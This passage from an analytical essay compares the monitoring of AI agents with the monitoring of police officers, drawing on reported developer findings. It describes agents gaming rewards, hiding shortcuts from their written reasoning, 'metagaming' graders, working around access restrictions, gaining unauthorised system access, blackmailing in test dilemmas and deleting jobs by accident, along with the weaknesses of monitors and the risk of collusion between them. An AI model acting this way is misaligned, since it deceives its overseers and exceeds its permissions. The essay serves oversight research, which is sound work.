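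More software then removes common kinds of false positive and summarises what remains. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and report strange behaviour to colleagues, who decide how thoroughly to investigate. They are less likely to pursue a rare failure that has no clear path to a major incident.

The system found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some of what agents do wrong. In one case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The cases Anthropic had identified did little harm.

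All this review happens after the agent has acted. Anthropic added faster checks after it disclosed, in July 2026, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In its internal security tests, a classifier now looks for attempts to escape the test environment and, when it detects one, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Police departments could not check officers this way, because they cannot pause a traffic stop while software reviews what the officer is about to say.

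### Rare misconduct and scarce reviewers

When monitors look for rare events, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. This is true for agents as it is for officers, and the events can be far rarer among agents. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others like them. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. That is about one in 120 million transcripts. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false positives to check.

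Misconduct can be much more common than this, depending on the model. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, an article on a French technology site, reports a test by the security company Gray Swan of how often agents take shortcuts to get a high score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8% of trials and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. A monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity as the invented police monitor would be correct in about 97% of its flags on Gemini, but only 13% of its flags on GPT. A developer that replaces its agent with a better-behaved one should therefore expect a larger share of its flags to be false, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

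Filtering out false positives saves reviewers' time but can also remove real cases. Anthropic's main monitor flags about 1% of the internal traffic it reads, and the next stage discards 95% of those flags, so about 50 of every 100,000 exchanges would remain flagged. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the next stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

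People at AI companies also dismiss valid flags, as San Francisco's police sergeant did. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for flaws such as a way to earn the reward without doing the task. It found that human reviewers had in some cases wrongly dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. By spring 2026, staff were creating environments faster than the company could vet them. Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. It has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

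The July incidents also involved a coverage failure like JPMorgan's. They happened in tests run by an outside partner, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and then found the fourth incident.

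### Rewarding the monitor's approval

Some police officers learned to give explanations of more than 25 words because the software rewarded explanations of that length. AI agents can learn similar habits much faster, because training directly adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward.

Anthropic found an example in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Adding many caveats may raise the honesty score that grading software gives an answer, but it can make the answer less useful to a reader who needs to know which caveat matters.

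The problem is worse if training teaches a model to conceal what a monitor needs to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

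If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A monitor that only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have reported an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

This was one small run, and neither Gemini 4 Argon nor any other released model came from it, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because in a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. An earlier OpenAI paper is consistent with this. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi summarises that paper as showing that models under enough training pressure learn to write reasoning that hides their intent, and argues that developers should never train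 on that reasoning.

Developers can agree with this rule and still break it. Anthropic works hard to avoid training on reasoning, but found that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its runs to do so. A developer therefore needs both a policy on what its training should reward and checks on what it did reward.

Training on a test can also make the test less informative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

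Training on close copies of the test improved results on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They also trained a model on examples in which the AI advised a user on the user's own ethical dilemma. This model matched the best results on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much training data, and it did better on the audits.

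The experiments used older and mostly smaller Claude models, and the audits were automated, so they may have missed some misconduct. The results still support the rule that the police trials suggested, which is to measure improvement with something other than the audit that people or agents trained for.

Never learning from a monitor's flags would be wasteful, since a developer that finds a flaw will want to fix it. But the developer can keep some monitors and test cases out of training and use them to check whether the fix worked. When Anthropic installed its new classifier in training environments, it modified the design to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier.

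### Planted cases and visible reasoning

Agents also differ from professionals in ways that make some parts of an audit easier and others harder:

| | Professional | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a case | Hard, because people remember and circumstances change | Easy, with one detail changed each time |
| Evidence of reasons | What the person says or writes | Written reasoning, which may leave things out |
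| Disputing a flag | The person, a union or a lawyer can object | Nobody has the job of objecting |
| Relation to the monitor | Software judges a human | Both may come from the same family of models |

Developers can run the same test on an AI agent a thousand times, with the agent remembering none of the earlier runs. A police department couldn't do the same with an officer, though it could send an actor to pose as a rude driver. Developers can also deliberately train a model to misbehave and check whether their auditors notice. In one such exercise that Anthropic describes, a person working with an AI auditor identified all three sabotaging models and accused neither of the two harmless ones. In another, the company's pre-release assessment missed a misaligned model whose bad behaviour hardly appeared in the situations it tested, though the monitoring system flagged that behaviour.

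Planted cases give developers an estimate of a monitor's sensitivity, which police departments rarely have. Anthropic's main monitor flagged every transcript in an artificial set that showed dangerous or scheming behaviour, and all five transcripts that staff had written for an exercise. But it flagged only five of seven internal transcripts that staff had chosen because the agent was reckless or created a security risk. Seven is too few to say much, but monitors may well do better on invented misconduct, which tends to be more obvious.

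A flagged transcript must also pass the later stages to reach a human reviewer. GovAI complains that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags planted transcripts, but not how often they reach a reviewer. In the April update's one small test of this, staff hid the five exercise transcripts in a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 28% and 99%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees have independently flagged, but as GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

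GovAI wants developers to publish the share of agents' work they monitor, the share of planted cases that reach a reviewer, the share that the reviewer then escalates, and how long detection takes. These figures would be just as useful for police software.

Planted cases reveal less about an agent if it behaves differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or overseen "metagaming". Its researchers found that one model did this more as training went on, and they warn that the reasoning may not stay visible in what a model writes. An officer who suspects that a driver is an actor will also change their behaviour and be polite, but a developer may run thousands of tests on an agent before learning that it recognised all of them.

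The other advantage that monitors of agents have is written reasoning. An agent may have written down its plan, whereas an officer's camera can't show why she searched a car. But the reasoning can mislead, as traders' explanations misled one monitor in Luo and colleagues' simulated market. A monitor should therefore check the reasoning, including any innocent explanation, against what the agent did.

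An agent also has no contract, union or career. This removes many of the disputes in earlier sections, but also a useful source of corrections, since officers and doctors complain about false flags. An agent will seldom report that the monitor wrongly stopped it, so the developer has to look for false positives itself. False positives interrupt useful work, and if the developer trains on them, the agent may learn to avoid acceptable actions, much as people do when monitoring has a chilling effect.

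### When monitor and agent are alike

Anthropic's monitors and agents are both Claude models. If their shared training taught them both that it is fine to bypass an inconvenient restriction, or left them with some other mistaken idea, the agent might act on it and the monitor might approve. Human institutions have this problem too. A police sergeant who reviews the squad where they learned the job may see nothing wrong with its habits. But a police force can find a reviewer with a different background more easily than a developer can find a capable model with very different training.

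Anthropic also checked whether one Claude model would deliberately cover up for another. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that the monitors had scored. They chose a substantial minority of these without relying on a model's score, for example at random or by keyword search. They found few cases where the monitors had missed something important, and no sign that a model had intentionally tampered with scores. Anthropic also staged a small number of cases in which a model could overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. The company admits that those cases were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model did most of the grading.

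These results are mildly reassuring about collusion but are weaker evidence about shared blind spots. Two models can make the same mistake without colluding, and a third from the same family may repeat it when grading them. The transcripts that people read without relying on a model's score are better evidence, although tens of hours covers only a tiny part of what the agents did.

A developer could reduce the overlap by using another company's model as a second monitor. That might mean sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, but the developer can avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. Simple records such as network logs also help, because they show which computers an agent contacted, regardless of how a monitor interprets the agent's reasons.

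Independence also matters for the people who judge the monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the company's August report for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Earlier in the year, a METR employee with more direct access spent three weeks testing the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

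Anthropic left its description of the worst weaknesses out of the public update, partly so that future models would not learn about them in training. That is a better reason than TrustStat's maker had for withholding its scoring method. An agent needs the rules but not a description of what the monitor misses, though an outside reviewer still needs both.

### Is the comparison with people misleading?

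A sceptic could object that police officers and doctors are a poor guide to how AI agents respond to monitoring. Officers resist it because they value their privacy, reputation and jobs. When training removes certain words from a model's reasoning, nobody has been offended or frightened, and calling the result "hiding" makes a statistical adjustment sound deliberate. The comparison might also lead developers to neglect options they don't have with people, such as rolling back training or switching the agent off.

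Much of this is right. The evidence about stress, trust and perceived autonomy among monitored workers is no reason to expect the same in agents, and consulting an agent before monitoring it would not serve the same purpose as consulting the officers' union. Agents are also easier to test, correct and replace.

But the lessons about error rates and rewards don't depend on feelings. When misconduct is rare, most flags are false, whether the subject is a person or a program. Any process that rewards a high score will favour whatever raises the score. In the Google run, that included leaving shortcuts unmentioned, which made the model's reasoning less informative and could happen without any intent to deceive.

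Language models may also resemble people somewhat more than other software does, because they learn from human writing. Kutasov and colleagues say that a model's knowledge of personas is "heavily informed by human psychology". They therefore trained models on stories about AIs that set healthy boundaries and handled criticism well, and misbehaviour on their tests fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This supports the comparison only modestly, since they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

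### The employees in an agent's logs

Monitoring an AI agent also means monitoring the people who use it. Anthropic's second monitor reads the instructions of most internal users. If an employee's agent deletes a colleague's computing jobs, a reviewer has to read the employee's instructions to tell whether the agent disobeyed. If the request was "clear everything, I need the machines by noon", the audit of the agent has produced evidence against the employee.

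No developer appears to have published a case of disciplining an employee over an agent's logs. But Anthropic has searched people's conversations with its models for signs of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes about 50,000 people who had access to the models through platforms for collecting human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones. A later scan of the contractors' messages flagged 1,197 transcripts. The scan covered chats, but agents' transcripts could be searched in the same way, and they can reveal more about how somebody does their job.

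An employer that keeps agents' transcripts for safety should therefore decide in advance whether managers may use them to judge staff. German law would probably also give a works council a say, because the transcripts would be a complete record of what each employee told an agent to do. Without clear limits on their use, employees may take sensitive tasks to an AI account the company doesn't record, as traders took business to WhatsApp.

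Employees can also weaken a monitor by turning it off. Nurses have disabled alarms that sounded too often, and a team under deadline might well do the same to a monitor that kept interrupting their agents with false alarms. But there seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has switched off a monitor because it was slow or often wrong. The contractors' filters were turned off by a mistaken setting, and the reviewers who dismissed correct flags on training environments left the monitor running.

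In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover all agents' work and that there were simple ways to disable it. By the end of August, it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A developer could also record each time somebody disables a monitor, and why. If the reason is usually that the monitor was wrong, the developer should improve the monitor's precision before blaming the staff.
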